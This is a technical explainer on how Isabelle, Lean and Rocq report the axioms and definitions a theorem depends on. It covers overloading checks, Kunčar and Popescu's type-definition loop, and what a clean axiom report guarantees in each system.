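### Definitions are axioms too

In Lean, a definition has a value that the kernel can substitute for its name, whereas in Isabelle, a definition adds a new constant and an axiom that equates it with an existing expression. A full list of the axioms behind an Isabelle theorem is therefore long and mostly unhelpful, because it includes every definition involved. An auditor needs to know whether those definitions are safe, and relies on Isabelle's checks for that.

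The simplest definition has the form `c ≡ t`, where `c` is new. Wenzel gives two further restrictions. First, `t` must not mention `c`. Otherwise an author could define `c` as "not `c`", which is a contradiction. Second, every type variable in `t` must also appear in the type of `c`. Suppose an author could define a true-or-false constant like this:

```text
c  ≡  any two elements of type 'a are equal
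```

Here `'a` stands for any type. The right side is true for a type with one element and false for the natural numbers. Since `c` is the same constant in both cases, it would have to be both true and false, which is also a contradiction.

These checks become harder with *overloading*, where one constant has separate definitions for different types. Isabelle needs this for type classes, so that `+` can mean one thing for numbers and another for matrices. The manual's example is a function `Length` that returns 0 for an empty tuple, 1 for a tuple with one entry, and so on, with a separate definition for each. An overloaded definition may also refer to the same constant at a simpler type, so Isabelle can't reject every definition that mentions its own constant. Instead, it must check whether a chain of definitions ever returns to its starting point.

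The `(unchecked)` option turns off this check for a particular definition. The manual calls the result a form of axiomatic specification and makes the user responsible for avoiding contradictions. Such a definition isn't an oracle either, so an auditor should also search the source for `unchecked`.

### Kunčar and Popescu's loop

Isabelle's checks on overloading have failed before. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) recounts the history. In 1997, Wenzel sketched a proof that overloaded definitions were safe, but it covered an idealized version of the system and excluded theories that mix overloaded definitions with type definitions. In 2006, Steven Obua found that Isabelle accepted overloaded definitions that led to contradictions. Several years later, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu rediscovered that an overloaded constant and a new type could form a loop that the earlier analyses had missed.

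The idea is easiest to see in outline. Start with an overloaded constant `c` that has no definition yet for true-or-false values, then add two definitions:

```text
T            a new type with one element for each member of {True, c}
c (as bool)  ≡  T has two different elements
```

If `c` is true, the set `{True, c}` has only one member, so `T` has one element and `c` is false. If `c` is false, the set has two members, so `T` has two elements and `c` is true. Either way there is a contradiction.

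A check that follows only constants misses the loop, because the definition of `c` mentions the type `T` rather than `c` itself, and the definition of `T` mentions `c`. An author could have used such a contradiction to prove any statement without an oracle or `axiomatization`, and the report would have been empty.

Kunčar and Popescu's repair tracks dependencies through types as well as constants. It requires that definitions of the same constant never overlap and that every chain of dependencies ends. They proved that a theory is consistent if it adds only definitions that pass these checks to the standard axioms of higher-order logic. Isabelle has tracked dependencies through types since Isabelle2016.

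Other researchers have since checked the argument by machine. *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2020) formalizes Kunčar and Popescu's model construction in HOL4, a related proof assistant, and corrects it in a few places. *Mechanisation of Model-theoretic Conservative Extension for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2021) shows that a new definition need not change the meaning of symbols that don't depend on it. This property is closer to what users expect of a definition than consistency alone. Both results are about the logic and its rules for definitions, so a bug in Isabelle's code could still let a bad definition through.

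### Clean reports in Isabelle, Rocq and Lean

The table shows what appears in each system's report. The Rocq column describes version 8.16.1, and the Lean column describes version 4.29 and later.

| What the theorem depends on | Lean: `#print axioms` | Rocq: `Print Assumptions` | Isabelle: `thm_oracles` |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unfinished proof | `sorryAx` | The lemma's own name | `skip_proof` |
| An axiom the author declared | Its name | Its name and type | Nothing |
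| Excluded middle | The three standard axioms | An axiom such as `classic` | Nothing |
| A result from compiled code | An axiom for each computation | Nothing | An oracle, for `eval` |
| A definition with a safety check off | Nothing | An entry naming the check | Nothing |
| A hypothesis in the statement | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

A clean report guarantees the least in Isabelle, where it rules out `sorry` and other oracles, but the theorem may still rest on a false axiom. In Rocq, "Closed under the global context" means that the search found no axioms, a stronger result than most Lean theorems get. In Lean, "clean" usually means that the report lists only the three standard axioms. For example, NASA JPL's *Zero-Axiom Policy* for a Lean project allows those three.

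Lean's and Rocq's reports are also more useful than Isabelle's when a proof depends on extra axioms. In February 2026, a message in Rute's Zulip discussion showed a Lean report that listed five axioms from a library for numerical calculation. Another participant then posted an AI-generated proof that one of them was false. If the same axioms had been declared in Isabelle through `axiomatization`, Isabelle's report would not have listed them, and readers would have had no reason to check them.

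The difference matters less for ordinary Isabelle/HOL work than the table suggests. Wenzel notes that users normally rely on definitions, so a search for `axiomatization` often finds nothing outside Isabelle's own libraries. For a proof from a stranger or an unreviewed AI system, the auditor can't assume that no axioms were added, and has to combine `thm_oracles` with a source search and a fresh build.
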